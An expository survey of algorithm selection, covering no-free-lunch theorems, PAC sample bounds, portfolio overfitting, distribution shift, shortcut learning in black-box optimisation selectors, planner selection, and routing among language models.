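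With this kind of score, which runs from 0 to 100 for each instance, two-step selection beat choosing directly among all the solvers by 33 points on constraint problems that can be solved directly or translated into SAT. The lead fell to 20 points when Zhang and colleagues scored the complete system. On the unweighted MaxSAT data, two-step selection went from slightly ahead to slightly behind.

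## What theory guarantees, and on what assumptions

Competitions measure how well selectors do on particular instances. Whether selectors will do as well on new instances depends on how those relate to the earlier ones. Without an assumption about this relationship, no selector is better than any other. If the new instances come from the same distribution as the training instances, a large enough training set guarantees that average performance will carry over.

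### The no free lunch theorem

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) studies algorithms that search a finite set of candidates for one with a low value. An instance is a function $f$ that gives each candidate a value from a finite list. The algorithm gets information about $f$ only by evaluating candidates one at a time, and it uses the values found so far to choose which new candidate to evaluate next.

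The theorem is that for any two algorithms $a$ and $b$, and any sequence $c$ of $m$ costs,

$$\sum_f P(c \mid f, m, a) = \sum_f P(c \mid f, m, b).$$

Here $P(c \mid f, m, a)$ is the probability that algorithm $a$ finds exactly the costs $c$, in that order, in its first $m$ trials on $f$. The sum covers every possible function. Any performance measure that depends only on the costs found therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

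Suppose there are three candidates and each costs 0 or 1, which makes eight possible functions. One algorithm always tries candidates 1, 2 and 3 in order. Another starts with candidate 1, then tries 2 if the cost was 0 and 3 if it was 1. In two trials, each algorithm finds each of the four possible cost sequences (0 then 0, 0 then 1, 1 then 0, and 1 then 1) on two of the functions. Both therefore find a cost of 0 on six of the eight functions, and so does every other algorithm.

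The objective values found so far can't be used to predict the rest, because among all the functions that fit them, each possible value is equally common at any untried candidate. Even when the goal is a low value, a program that moves towards lower values therefore does no better on average than one that moves towards higher values.

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to selectors too. A selector that tries a few candidate solutions, computes features from their objective values and then picks a search algorithm is itself a rule for deciding which candidate to try next. Wolpert and Macready also consider running two algorithms for a while and continuing with the one that has done better. Averaged over all pairs of algorithms, this is no better than continuing with the one that has done worse, even on a single fixed function.

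The same difficulty arises when learning from past instances. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares cross-validation with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method with the worst score on held-out data. The two do equally well on inputs outside the training data when averaged over all possible relations between inputs and outputs. Preferring cross-validation, as nearly everyone would, therefore requires an assumption about the world.

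### Why selection can still work

Averaging over all functions is a mathematical device, and Wolpert stresses that it is not a claim about the problems people face. Almost all functions have far less structure than those problems. A SAT formula with 20 variables has 1,048,576 assignments, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ functions that mark each assignment as satisfying or not. There are only $2^{80{,}000}$ files of 10 kilobytes, so almost none of these functions could be stored in a file of that size.

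The theorem also measures performance by the number of trials and ignores running time. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, a standard optimisation method that discards whole groups of candidates after examining partial solutions. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover SAT solvers that read the formula and rule out many assignments at once.

The theorem also holds when the average covers only one function and every way of shuffling its costs among the candidates. But real problems don't come in such sets. Two travelling-salesman tours that differ by a small detour have similar lengths, and shuffling would destroy that pattern. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* derives the exact conditions for such results and concludes that we cannot expect those conditions to hold. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014)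 finds no such theorem except in a few extreme cases.

Wolpert and Macready warn, however, that structure in real problems does not by itself justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to suit that structure. Training instances can provide evidence of the structure if later instances share it.

### How many training instances are enough

Gupta and Roughgarden (2015) formalize this condition in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*. Each algorithm has a score between 0 and $H$ on each instance, where lower is better. The goal is to use a sample of instances from the unknown distribution to find an algorithm whose expected score is close to the lowest available. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The chosen algorithm may be slightly worse than the best, and there is a small chance that the sample is misleading.

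The simplest method is per-set selection, which keeps the solver with the best average performance on the sample, but that solver may have done well by luck. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this kind of selection to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. The more poor archers take part, the more likely it is that one of them hits the bullseye and gets picked.

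A bound on this risk takes two steps. Scale the costs so that they run from 0 to 1, and let $\mu$ be one solver's expected cost and $\hat\mu$ its average on $n$ independent instances. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average is off by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$P(|\hat\mu - \mu| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $M$ solvers, the chance that at least one average is that far off is no more than the sum of the separate chances, $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This step is the union bound, and it holds even if the solvers tend to fail on the same instances. Setting the sum equal to the acceptable risk $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

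$$n = \frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 30 solvers, a margin of 5% of the cost range and 95% confidence, the number of instances needed is $\ln(1{,}200)/0.005$, or about 1,420. The solver with the best measured average is then at most 10% of the range worse than the best solver, since its measured average may be 5% of the range too low and the best solver's 5% too high.

The same formula applies to selectors if $M$ is the number of selectors that training could produce. The table uses the same margin and confidence. In its last two rows, the selector may assign any of 30 solvers to each combination of feature values.

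| Choosing among | Number of choices | Instances needed |
|---|---|---|
| One solver | 1 | 740 |
| 30 solvers | 30 | 1,420 |
| 3,000 solvers | 3,000 | 2,340 |
| Selectors with one yes-or-no feature | 900 | 2,100 |
| Selectors with ten yes-or-no features | $30^{1{,}024}$ | 697,000 |

Adding solvers requires few extra instances, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of $M$. Unrestricted selectors need many more because each combination of features needs its own evidence, and ten binary features already have 1,024 combinations.

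Halving the margin takes four times as many instances. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, PAR10 runs up to 50,000, so a 5% margin is 2,500 seconds. Estimating all 30 averages to within 100 seconds would take about 886,000 instances. The formula has to hold for every possible distribution of scores, so far fewer instances are often enough in practice. But it requires the instances to be independent, and duplicates like those Szeider found in the mixed SAT data break that condition.

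Counting is impossible when there are infinitely many algorithms, for instance one for each value of a continuous parameter. Gupta and Roughgarden use the pseudo-dimension $d$ instead. It is the largest number of instances for which one can set a threshold cost for each, so that for every subset of the instances, some algorithm exceeds the thresholds on exactly that subset. The number of instances needed is then proportional to

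$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For a finite portfolio, $d$ is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, so it is less than 5 for 30 solvers. Gupta and Roughgarden prove that many infinite families, including simple greedy rules, also have a small $d$. One of their examples is the US government's 2016 auction to buy back television frequencies, which used a greedy rule to decide the order in which stations dropped out. Its designers compared versions of the rule on artificial instances. The theory supports this approach if the family of rules is simple and the artificial instances resemble the real ones.

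Restricting the selector helps in the same way. A model that predicts running time as a weighted sum of $k$ features has a pseudo-dimension of at most $k$, whereas a selector that can choose freely for each combination of $k$ yes-or-no features has to cover $2^k$ cases. But the resulting guarantee concerns the accuracy of the predictions, and it assumes that the portfolio has already been chosen.

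### Why a larger portfolio can be worse

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, cover both steps together. They consider one program with an adjustable parameter. Training picks a portfolio of $\kappa$ settings and a selector that chooses among them. With high probability, the gap between the selector's average performance on the training instances and its expected performance on new ones is at most

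$$\tilde{O}\left(H\sqrt{\frac{\bar d + \kappa \log t}{N}}\right).$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors, so the bound describes how the gap grows but gives no exact number. The other terms are:

- $N$ is the number of training instances, and $H$ is the range of the performance measure.
- $\kappa$ is the number of settings in the portfolio.
- $t$ limits how often performance can change as the parameter varies. On any one instance, the parameter's range splits into at most $t$ intervals, and performance is constant within each.
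- $\bar d$ is the Natarajan dimension, which measures the selector's flexibility. It is the largest number of instances for which one can name two options each, so that every combination of picks is the choice of some available selector.

The term $\kappa \log t$ reflects the freedom to fit the settings themselves to the training instances. Balcan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this freedom makes a large portfolio overfit even with an extremely simple selector. In practice, the selector usually also becomes more flexible as the portfolio grows. For a selector that uses weighted sums of $m$ features, $\bar d$ grows in proportion to $m\kappa$, so doubling the portfolio roughly doubles both terms, and keeping the same bound takes about twice as many training instances.

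A larger portfolio also has an advantage, because an oracle choosing from it can only do better. Balcan and colleagues put the two effects into one guarantee. If higher scores are better, the selector's expected performance is at least

$$\alpha \cdot \text{OPT}_\kappa - \beta - \epsilon - \tilde{O}\left(H\sqrt{\frac{\bar d + \kappa}{N}}\right),$$

where $\text{OPT}_\kappa$ is what an oracle would achieve with the best possible portfolio of $\kappa$ settings. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how close the chosen portfolio comes to the best one on the training instances. Greedy construction guarantees an $\alpha$ of about 63% with $\beta = 0$. The last number, $\epsilon$, is how far the selector falls short of the oracle on the training instances.

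They tested the trade-off on CPLEX, a commercial program for integer programming, by varying a parameter that controls how it divides up the search. The instances were auctions in which bidders make offers for bundles of goods and the program finds the best set of winning bids. Half had 200 bids for 100 goods, and the other half had 400 bids for 200 goods. They measured performance by the size of the search tree, where smaller is better.

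Balcan and colleagues built a portfolio of ten settings greedily from 1,000 instances. For each setting, they trained a random forest on between 100 and 200,000 instances to predict tree size from 140 features. The selector then picked the setting with the smallest predicted tree. With 200,000 training instances, results on 10,000 test instances kept improving as the portfolio grew to ten settings, although the gap between training and test results widened. In a second experiment, with portfolios of up to 20 settings and only 100 or 1,000 training instances, adding settings beyond a certain number made the test results worse. The same effect may explain why SATzilla improved slightly when its developers removed a solver.

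### When future instances are different

All these bounds assume that the training instances and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) gives the example of using data from January to June to choose an algorithm for July. The guarantee holds only if July's problems come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. In *Unlock the Power of Algorithm Features* (2024), Wu, Zhong and colleagues note that most earlier work on selection makes this assumption without stating it. The assumption remains common. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) also assumes a single environment and leaves distribution shift to future work.

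When future instances come from a different distribution, the training averages are still good estimates of performance on the old one. How well they estimate performance on the new one depends on how far apart the two distributions are. A common measure is the total variation distance $\rho$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of instances. If performance is scored from 0 to 1, a solver's expected score changes by at most $\rho$. Suppose one in ten future instances is of a kind that never occurred in training, and the rest follow the old distribution. Then $\rho$ is 0.1, and a 5% margin of error becomes 15%. If a selector is trained only on random formulas and used only on industrial ones, $\rho$ is 1, and the training averages guarantee nothing about its performance.

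*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) gives a guarantee of the same form for stopping solvers early. It uses past instances to learn when a solver's current answer is good enough. If the answer is within the chosen tolerance with a probability of at least 95% on the old distribution, the guaranteed probability falls to $95\% - \rho$ on the new one. This is useful when $\rho$ is small, but users rarely know $\rho$ in advance.

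Wu and colleagues derive an error bound for selectors that also use features of the solvers, such as statistics about their code. Part of the bound grows with the 3/4 power of the chi-square distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, so doubling the distance multiplies that part by about 1.7. They advise against large models when the shift between distributions is big. The bound gives this advice limited support, because it is only an upper limit and the actual error need not grow in the same way.

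Another approach prepares for distribution shift during training. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) tunes optimisation algorithms for the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the training sample. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) proves bounds for robust training methods with a limited number of training examples. Neither paper is specific to selectors, but both assume limited shift instead of none. The user has to choose the limit. If it is too low, the real shift falls outside it, and if it is too high, the algorithm is too conservative and performs worse on ordinary instances.

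Some shifts are easier to handle because their form is known, such as the shift from a small random sample to the full data set. In *From Large to Small Datasets*, Chatziafratis, Karmarkar and Vitercik (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, the clustering method that is most accurate on a small random sample of a huge data set is also the most accurate on all of it. In their experiments, as little as 5% of the data was enough to identify that method.

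Some guarantees don't assume that instances come from a distribution. Gupta and Roughgarden consider instances that arrive one at a time in an arbitrary sequence, and compare the learner with the best single algorithm in hindsight. For a finite portfolio, a standard method is to pick solvers at random, with probabilities that shrink exponentially as a solver's total loss (its running time, for example) grows. With 30 solvers and 680 instances, the method's expected average loss exceeds the best single solver's by at most 5% of the range of possible losses, whatever the instances are. But the method requires every solver's loss on each past instance, and the guarantee is relative to the best single solver, not the oracle. For infinite families of algorithms, coming close to the best single algorithm can be impossible, because a tiny change in a parameter may change the loss abruptly. *Technical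 Perspective*, a commentary on Gupta and Roughgarden's work, describes later research that overcomes this when the abrupt changes are sufficiently spread out.

None of these methods guarantees a good choice on the first instance of an unfamiliar kind. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) found that predictions for function types absent from the training data were worse than predicting the average in all 36 conditions tested, including those with remedies for other kinds of distribution shift.

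## How selectors do on unfamiliar problems

Researchers have usually tested selectors on new instances of familiar problems. Xu and colleagues, for example, pooled SAT formulas from several competitions and split them at random into training and test sets, so similar formulas could end up in both. Newer tests exclude whole kinds of problem from training. Most of these tests are in black-box optimisation, where selectors that scored well on familiar problems have often done no better than the single best solver on unfamiliar ones.

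### Black-box optimisation

Black-box optimisation is the search for the inputs that minimise a function when nobody has a usable formula for it. Finding the function's value at any point may take a simulation or an experiment, which can be expensive (Muñoz, Sun and colleagues, 2015, *Algorithm selection for black-box continuous optimization problems*). For example, an engineer might choose ten measurements of a car body, run a crash simulation that gives a single number for the damage, and then try other measurements. A solver is a method for deciding what to try next, given the results so far.

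Researchers often describe such a function as a landscape. If it has two inputs, these can be map coordinates, with the function's value as the height, and the solver searches for the lowest point. This is easy in a smooth bowl. In a landscape with many valleys, a solver may get stuck in one that isn't the deepest. On a flat plain, small steps don't show which direction leads down, and in a deceptive landscape the overall slope leads away from the lowest point.

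The standard test suite is BBOB (Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking). It has 24 functions in five groups, ranging from functions whose inputs can be optimised one at a time to functions with many valleys and no clear overall pattern. Each function comes in many versions, called instances, which are mostly shifted or otherwise transformed copies, so that a solver can't succeed by always searching in the same place. An instance's dimension is its number of inputs.

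A program can compute features of a SAT formula by reading it, but a black box reveals only the values at the points someone has tried. Kerschke and colleagues credit Mersmann and others with the first features designed for this setting, in 2011. Their method, exploratory landscape analysis, evaluates the function at a sample of points, often several hundred, and computes statistics such as:

- how the values are distributed
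- how well a flat or simply curved surface fits them
- whether the best points lie close together
- how closely a point's value depends on its distance from the best point.

Other features measure how rugged the landscape is or whether its valleys together form a funnel, according to *Comprehensive Feature-Based Landscape Analysis of Continuous and Constrained Optimization Problems* (2017).

In an early study, *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems By Combining Exploratory Landscape Analysis* (2017), a selector using a small set of landscape features had half the average relative running time of the single best solver.

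### New instances or new functions

There are two common ways to test a selector on BBOB. A leave-instance-out test trains it on some instances of all 24 functions and tests it on other instances of the same functions. A leave-function-out test trains it on 23 functions and tests it on the one left out, usually repeating this for each function.

Instances of the same function tend to have similar features and to suit the same solvers. In a leave-instance-out test, a selector can therefore do well by recognising the function and running whichever solver did best on it in training. This similarity does no harm when BBOB is used to compare solvers. *On the Structural (Dis)Agreement of Landscape Representations in Black-Box Optimization* (2026) points out that BBOB's designers did not intend it for algorithm selection.

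Petelin and Cenikj (2025) demonstrated the problem in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* with features designed to be useless. For each feature, they multiplied the function's values at the sampled points by a random constant, applied a randomly chosen operation such as a sine or a square root, and recorded the average or some other summary. These features ignore where the points are, so they contain almost no information about the shape of the landscape.

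They then trained random forests to rank five solvers on 15 five-dimensional instances of each function. The table gives the approximate share of solver pairs that each method misordered in the leave-instance-out test.

| Basis for the ranking | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Each solver's average rank in training | 30% |
| Features designed to be useless | 13% |
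| 85 landscape features | 10% |
| Only the name of the function | 5% |

The useless features did almost as well as the landscape features, and the function's name did better than either. But the name doesn't help when the function wasn't in the training data. In the leave-function-out test, all the methods except random guessing did about equally well, so none was much better than using each solver's average rank.

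Petelin and Cenikj conclude that a leave-instance-out test can't tell good landscape features from bad ones, not that the features are uninformative. They also consider BBOB a poor basis for leave-function-out tests, because it has few functions and those functions differ greatly. A leave-instance-out test is appropriate when a selector will only be used on variants of known problems, for example in a factory that optimises the same process every week with slightly different materials. Petelin and Cenikj ask researchers who use the test to justify it in this way.

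Testing a model on functions left out of training can still give misleading results. Many researchers measure a solver's performance by how far its best value is from the lowest possible one. A distance of 0.03 is tiny if the function's values range from 0 to 10,000, but not if they range from 0 to 1. Petelin and Cenikj trained a model on one feature, the difference between the highest and lowest sampled values. On the left-out functions, it predicted these distances with an error orders of magnitude smaller than always predicting the average would give. But when they used the predictions to rank the solvers, the advantage disappeared. The model had learned the scale of each function's values, which doesn't help in choosing a solver.

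### The Rubber Ruler Test

Petelin and Cenikj compare these failures to a well-known image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Relying on a cue that accompanies the right answer only in the training data is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* introduces the Rubber Ruler Test for detecting it in selectors.

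The test relies on some solvers using only the order of the values they find. CMA-ES, a widely used solver, tries a batch of points, ranks them and moves its search towards the best ones. It treats three points with the values 1, 2 and 10 exactly as it would if the values were 1, 8 and 10. Stretching the values without changing their order therefore makes no difference to CMA-ES.

This kind of stretching does change many landscape features. Researchers often rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 before computing features, which removes differences in units but not the effect of stretching. In the example, the rescaled values are 0, 0.11 and 1 before stretching and 0, 0.78 and 1 afterwards, so their average rises from 0.37 to 0.59.

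The test stretches each test instance with a different random function,

$$\psi(t) = \frac{\int_0^t e^{s(u)}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{s(u)}\,du},$$

where $t$ is the rescaled value and $s$ is a random smooth curve. Since $e^{s(u)}$ is always positive, $\psi$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 and never changes the order of two values. It spreads values out where $s$ is high and squeezes them together where $s$ is low.

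In the main experiment, a neural network predicted the probability that CMA-ES would find a better value than another solver that uses only the order, Adaptive Nelder–Mead. It learned from 100 instances of each BBOB function, in ten dimensions, and the researchers tested it on ten others. They measured the quality of the predictions by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2},$$

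where $y$ is the true probability, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average of the true probabilities. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting $\bar y$ scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

With all 59 landscape features, $R^2$ was 0.85 on the original test instances and 0.23 on the stretched ones, although each solver performed identically on both sets. Stretching the values leaves 36 of the features unchanged, and a model with only those 36 scored 0.45 on both sets. The full model did worse than this on the stretched instances because it relied heavily on the other 23 features.

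One remedy is to replace the sampled values with their ranks before computing the features. The next table gives $R^2$ before and after stretching for three pairs of solvers. CMA-ES and Nelder–Mead use only the order of the values. SHADE and L-SHADE use the order to search and the values to adjust their settings. BOBYQA and Dual Annealing use the values to search.

| Features computed from | CMA-ES, Nelder–Mead | SHADE, L-SHADE | BOBYQA, Dual Annealing |
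|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.85 → 0.23 | 0.77 → 0.20 | 0.78 → −0.80 |
| Ranks | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.63 → −0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 → 0.25 | 0.76 → 0.18 | 0.78 → −0.80 |

Using ranks made the predictions stable for the first two pairs but lowered scores on the original instances. Giving the model both kinds of features did not help, because it still relied on the values. None of the options in the table worked for BOBYQA and Dual Annealing. Changing the values also changes how these two solvers perform, so their low scores alone are not evidence of shortcut learning.

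Another remedy is to add a stretched copy of each training instance and run the solvers on it. For CMA-ES and Nelder–Mead, this raised $R^2$ on instances stretched in other ways from 0.26 to 0.69 when the model had both kinds of features. On the original instances, $R^2$ fell from 0.85 to 0.76. Doubling the training set with ordinary instances instead barely changed the scores on stretched instances, so the improvement did not come just from having more data.

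Poor predictions hurt the choice of solver less than one might expect from these figures. The researchers also built a selector for all six solvers and compared it with the single best solver, a version of CMA-ES. With value-based features, the selector won 70% of the comparisons on the original instances and 60% on the stretched ones. The oracle won about 75% on both, and 50% would mean that selection gained nothing. By win rate, the selector therefore closed 80% of the gap between the single best solver and the oracle on the original instances, but only 39% on the stretched ones. With rank-based features, it closed 57% and 47%. The small advantage of rank-based features on the stretched instances may be due to chance.

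The result is clear evidence that selectors can learn shortcuts, but it comes from artificial changes to 24 functions, so it does not show how often they do. The drop from 0.85 remains large when the analysis allows for a different choice of functions, but the full model might then not do worse than the one with 36 features.

The remedies did not help with unfamiliar functions either. The researchers repeated the experiment, leaving out one function at a time, for every combination of the three solver pairs, the three kinds of input in the table, training with and without stretched copies, and two families of features. Across these 36 combinations, the median $R^2$ ranged from −0.94 to −0.16. For CMA-ES and Nelder–Mead, the value-based features had scored 0.85 on new instances of known functions but scored −0.86 on new functions. Always predicting the average of the training functions would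 score between about −0.09 and zero in such a test, so most of these models did much worse than a constant guess.

### From test functions to robots and drones

A still harder test is to train a selector on one benchmark and test it on another. *A Survey of Features Used for Representing Black-box Single-objective Continuous Optimization* (2024) cites studies on artificial functions in which such selectors did not beat a simple baseline. Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026) added practical problems in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*. They used two synthetic suites, BBOB and the 47-function CEC, along with 400 problems of planning a robot's movements and 400 of planning a drone's path around obstacles.

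One study ran eight solvers on problems with 6 to 30 dimensions, trained a separate random forest on each of four benchmarks, and tested each forest on all four. The baseline was the solver with the best average on the training benchmark. Selectors were scored on a scale from 0, for always choosing the worst solver, to 1, for always choosing the best.

In six dimensions, selectors mostly failed to beat the baseline on other benchmarks. The main exception was the transfer from CEC to drone paths, where the selector led by as much as 0.8. A lead that large is possible only if the baseline scored 0.2 or less, so the best solver on CEC must have been close to the worst choice for the drones. Rescaling the values before computing features cut the lead to between 0.1 and 0.4. Cenikj and colleagues suggest that rescaling removed useful information about the size of the values. The raw features may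 also have been so unlike those in training that the forest chose a better solver by luck.

Transfer from CEC to drone paths also worked in 12 and 18 dimensions, as did transfer from BBOB with some ways of computing the features. In 24 and 30 dimensions, selectors trained on the robot problems beat the baseline by about 0.1 to 0.2. The direction of transfer, the dimension and how the features were prepared all mattered, and it would have been hard to predict which combinations would work.

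Many selectors chose the same solver for almost every problem. In six dimensions, those trained on BBOB chose EBOwithCMAR 90% of the time, and those trained on drone paths chose APGSK-IMODE 96% of the time. If one solver is best on most of the training instances, choosing it almost every time gives a small training error. Such a selector scores about the same as the baseline and, like the baseline, does poorly if another solver is best on the new problems. Another solver was best on the new problems here, as the table of solvers with the best average performance shows.

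| Dimensions | BBOB and CEC | Robots | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | EBOwithCMAR | APGSK-IMODE | APGSK-IMODE |
| 12 | EBOwithCMAR | EBOwithCMAR | EA4eig |
| 18 | EBOwithCMAR | AGSK | EA4eig |
| 24 and 30 | EA4eig | AGSK | EA4eig |

When Cenikj and colleagues merged the four benchmarks and trained on part of the mixture, all the selectors beat the baseline. Training on more varied problems is good practical advice, but this test was easier because the training data included robot and drone problems much like those in the test set, and a selector could gain simply by identifying which benchmark a problem came from.

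### Why selectors fail on new problems

The features of a new problem may be far from any in the training data. To test this, Cenikj and colleagues pooled the problems from two benchmarks and paired those with similar features. Similar benchmarks would produce many mixed pairs, with one problem from each. In 30 dimensions, the number of mixed pairs reached 69% of the maximum for BBOB and CEC, but was near zero for most comparisons involving robots or drones. A random forest predicts by averaging the results of training instances, so it has little basis for a prediction when none are similar to the new problem. This cause of poor predictions is the easiest to detect because comparing features doesn't require running the solvers.

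Spurious cues can mislead a selector even when the features look ordinary. In the Rubber Ruler Test, a typical affected feature changed by no more than about a third of its standard deviation on any test instance, so a check for unusual features could easily miss the change. The remedy is to remove information that the solvers don't use, or to vary it during training so that the model stops relying on it.

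Two problems can also have similar features but different best solvers. Cenikj and colleagues report that an earlier study of four benchmarks found such cases. This limit is built into Rice's model, and only features that distinguish the two problems can remove it.

Finally, the best solver on the new problems may differ from the best one on the training problems. If APGSK-IMODE almost never won in training, the selector is unlikely to choose it, however accurately the features describe the landscape. Correcting this requires running all the solvers on at least a few of the new problems.

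These causes often occur together, and a test on a new benchmark does not separate them. The Rubber Ruler Test can isolate spurious cues because it does not change which solver is best, as long as the solvers use only the order of values. For the failures on robots and drones, there is evidence that the features were distant and that the best solver had changed, but no measurement of how much each contributed.

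A selector's performance can decline gradually as problems become less like its training data. Cenikj and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment that trained a model on BBOB functions and tested it on blends of them. The model ranked solvers well on blends that resembled the training functions, but its advantage over average ranks shrank to nothing as the blends became less similar.

### Where selectors held up: planning

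The evidence from planning is more encouraging. Planning tasks are grouped into domains, such as stacking blocks, and all tasks in a domain follow the same rules. Because these tasks share a structure, Ferber and Seipp (2022), in *Explainable Planner Selection for Classical Planning*, kept each domain entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. They used a portfolio of 17 planners and 2,439 tasks, most of them from competitions held between 1998 and 2018. Each task was solvable by at least one planner, so an oracle would solve them all.

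On unfamiliar domains, the single best planner solved 73.5% of the tasks, and almost all of the 96 selectors that Ferber and Seipp tried did better. The random forests averaged 81.9%, which closes 32% of the gap. The best selector used linear regression on simple features of the task description, such as the number of actions. It solved 87.7%, which closes 54% of the gap, but this figure is somewhat optimistic because the selector was picked as the best of 96 on the test results. With all the available features, the same method solved only 74.8% because it fitted the training domains too closely.

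Two studies trained selectors on older tasks and tested them on 145 tasks from the 2018 competition. *Online Planner Selection with Graph Neural Networks and Adaptive Scheduling* (Ma, Ferber and colleagues, 2018) compared a graph neural network with Delfi, the winner of that year's track for optimal plans. Ferber and Seipp tested simpler models. The table combines their results. The fixed schedule runs the same three planners for ten minutes each on every task.

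| Method | Tasks solved | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60.6% | −12% |
| Single best planner in training | 64.8% | 0% |
| Simple neural network | 70.8% | 17% |
| Random forest, Ferber and Seipp | 76.8% | 34% |
| Decision tree | 82.7% | 51% |
| Linear regression | 86.2% | 61% |
| Delfi | 86.9% | 63% |
| Graph neural network | 87.6% | 65% |
| Fixed schedule of three planners | 92.4% | 78% |

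All the selectors beat the planner that did best in training, but that planner was only slightly better than a random choice on the 2018 tasks. The decision tree closed half the gap even though it ran one planner, SymBA\*, on almost every task. SymBA\* was the best planner on the 2018 tasks but not on the training tasks. Delfi and the graph neural network solved only six or seven more tasks than the tree, so much of their advantage over the baseline could have come from a better default planner rather than from choosing a planner for each task.

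Some of the success also depended on a lucky training run. Ferber and Seipp report that when Delfi's developers retrained it, the new versions varied widely and did not match the winning one. Ma and colleagues trained the same kind of network on ten different splits that kept tasks from the same domain together, and it solved an average of 82.1% of the 2018 tasks. Their graph neural network averaged 85.6%.

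The fixed schedule solved more tasks than any selector in the table without using features. Its result depends on the number of planners. Schedules of two, four and five solved 85.5%, 89.7% and 87.6%, and nobody would have known beforehand that three was best. But Fast Downward Stone Soup, the schedule that won in 2011, also solved 92.4%. When a planner solves a task, it usually does so quickly, so trying several planners takes little time and protects against a wrong prediction. Ma and colleagues applied the same idea by letting their selector switch planners halfway through the 30 minutes, which raised its average over the ten splits from 85.6% to 91.1%.

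A selector that wins one competition may do poorly in the next. IBaCoP2, which uses predictions to choose a set of planners for each task, won the 2014 competition's track in which plans need not be optimal, according to its developers in *IBaCoP-2018 and IBaCoP2-2018*. Ma and colleagues report that an updated version came only 12th in 2018, although its portfolio included some of that year's best planners. Its competitors had also changed, so the fall in rank does not measure the effect of distribution shift alone.

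Selectors may have transferred better in planning than in black-box optimisation because the planning selectors were trained on twenty years of varied domains, while the black-box selectors were trained on 24 functions. Planning selectors can also read the task's description, while black-box selectors have to estimate landscape features from a sample of points.

### SAT competitions as a test

SATzilla's medals are evidence that selection can work on formulas from later years than the training data, but weaker evidence that it can work on unfamiliar kinds of formula. Random formulas are generated by a set procedure, so one year's may closely resemble the previous year's, and SATzilla was not entered in the industrial category in 2007. Features can also become outdated, as SATzilla's had by the time Shavit and Hoos rebuilt them.

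*DaSAThco* (2025) reports better results for a system that uses a language model to generate a portfolio of SAT solver configurations and learns to choose among them based on an instance's features. It reports robust performance on formulas from outside the system's training domains, whereas earlier methods tuned a solver for one data set at a time.

Another approach is to keep learning during use. *GraSS* (2024) notes that selectors which learn from each new instance avoid a mismatch between training and test data, but perform worse at first. The poor start may not matter much to someone with thousands of similar formulas to solve, but with a single unfamiliar formula, the selector has nothing to learn from yet.

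## From 2023: choosing among language models

In Rice's terms, prompts are the instances, language models are the solvers and a router is the selector. Li, Zhang and colleagues note in *LLMRouterBench* (2026) that companies have built routers into products, including OpenAI's GPT-5.

Most routers turn the prompt into a text embedding, a list of numbers like those ZeroFolio computes for formulas, and compare it with the embeddings of earlier prompts. They rarely use hand-made features. Performance usually means whether the answer is correct, but price also matters. On one set of test questions from LLMRouterBench, GPT-5 cost $125.60 and the open model Qwen3-235B cost $6.93.

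Many models also tie, because when an answer is either right or wrong, every model that gets it right is equally good. Two SAT solvers, by contrast, almost never take exactly the same time. A model can also answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time, because it generates text partly at random.

Language models' answers are also harder to check than SAT solvers'. Running all the SAT solvers at once matches the oracle because a solution is quick to verify. With language models, the same approach gives conflicting answers, and someone still has to decide which is right. The oracle in routing research picks a model that answered correctly whenever there is one, which requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

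### Routers and cascades

A router chooses a model before any model has answered. A cascade sends the prompt to a cheap model first, judges the answer, and passes the prompt to a more expensive model if the answer seems poor. A cascade is a schedule, like those used for solvers, but it needs a way to judge answers because a wrong answer is harder to detect than a timeout.

The best-known early examples are FrugalGPT, a cascade from 2023, and RouteLLM, a router from 2024. FrugalGPT trains a small model to score answers and moves on to the next model when the score is below a threshold. RouteLLM chooses between a strong model and a weak one. It learns from human preference data to estimate the probability that people would prefer the strong model's answer, and uses the strong model when this probability is high enough. Researchers now use both mainly as baselines.

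If the cheap model costs $c_1$ per prompt, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and the cascade passes on a share $e$ of the prompts, the average cost is about

$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

At the prices above, asking Qwen3-235B first adds 5.5% to the cost of GPT-5, so the cascade saves money if it keeps more than about 5.5% of Qwen3-235B's answers. However, it may keep wrong answers. A router avoids the cost of discarded answers, but it has to choose a model using only the prompt.

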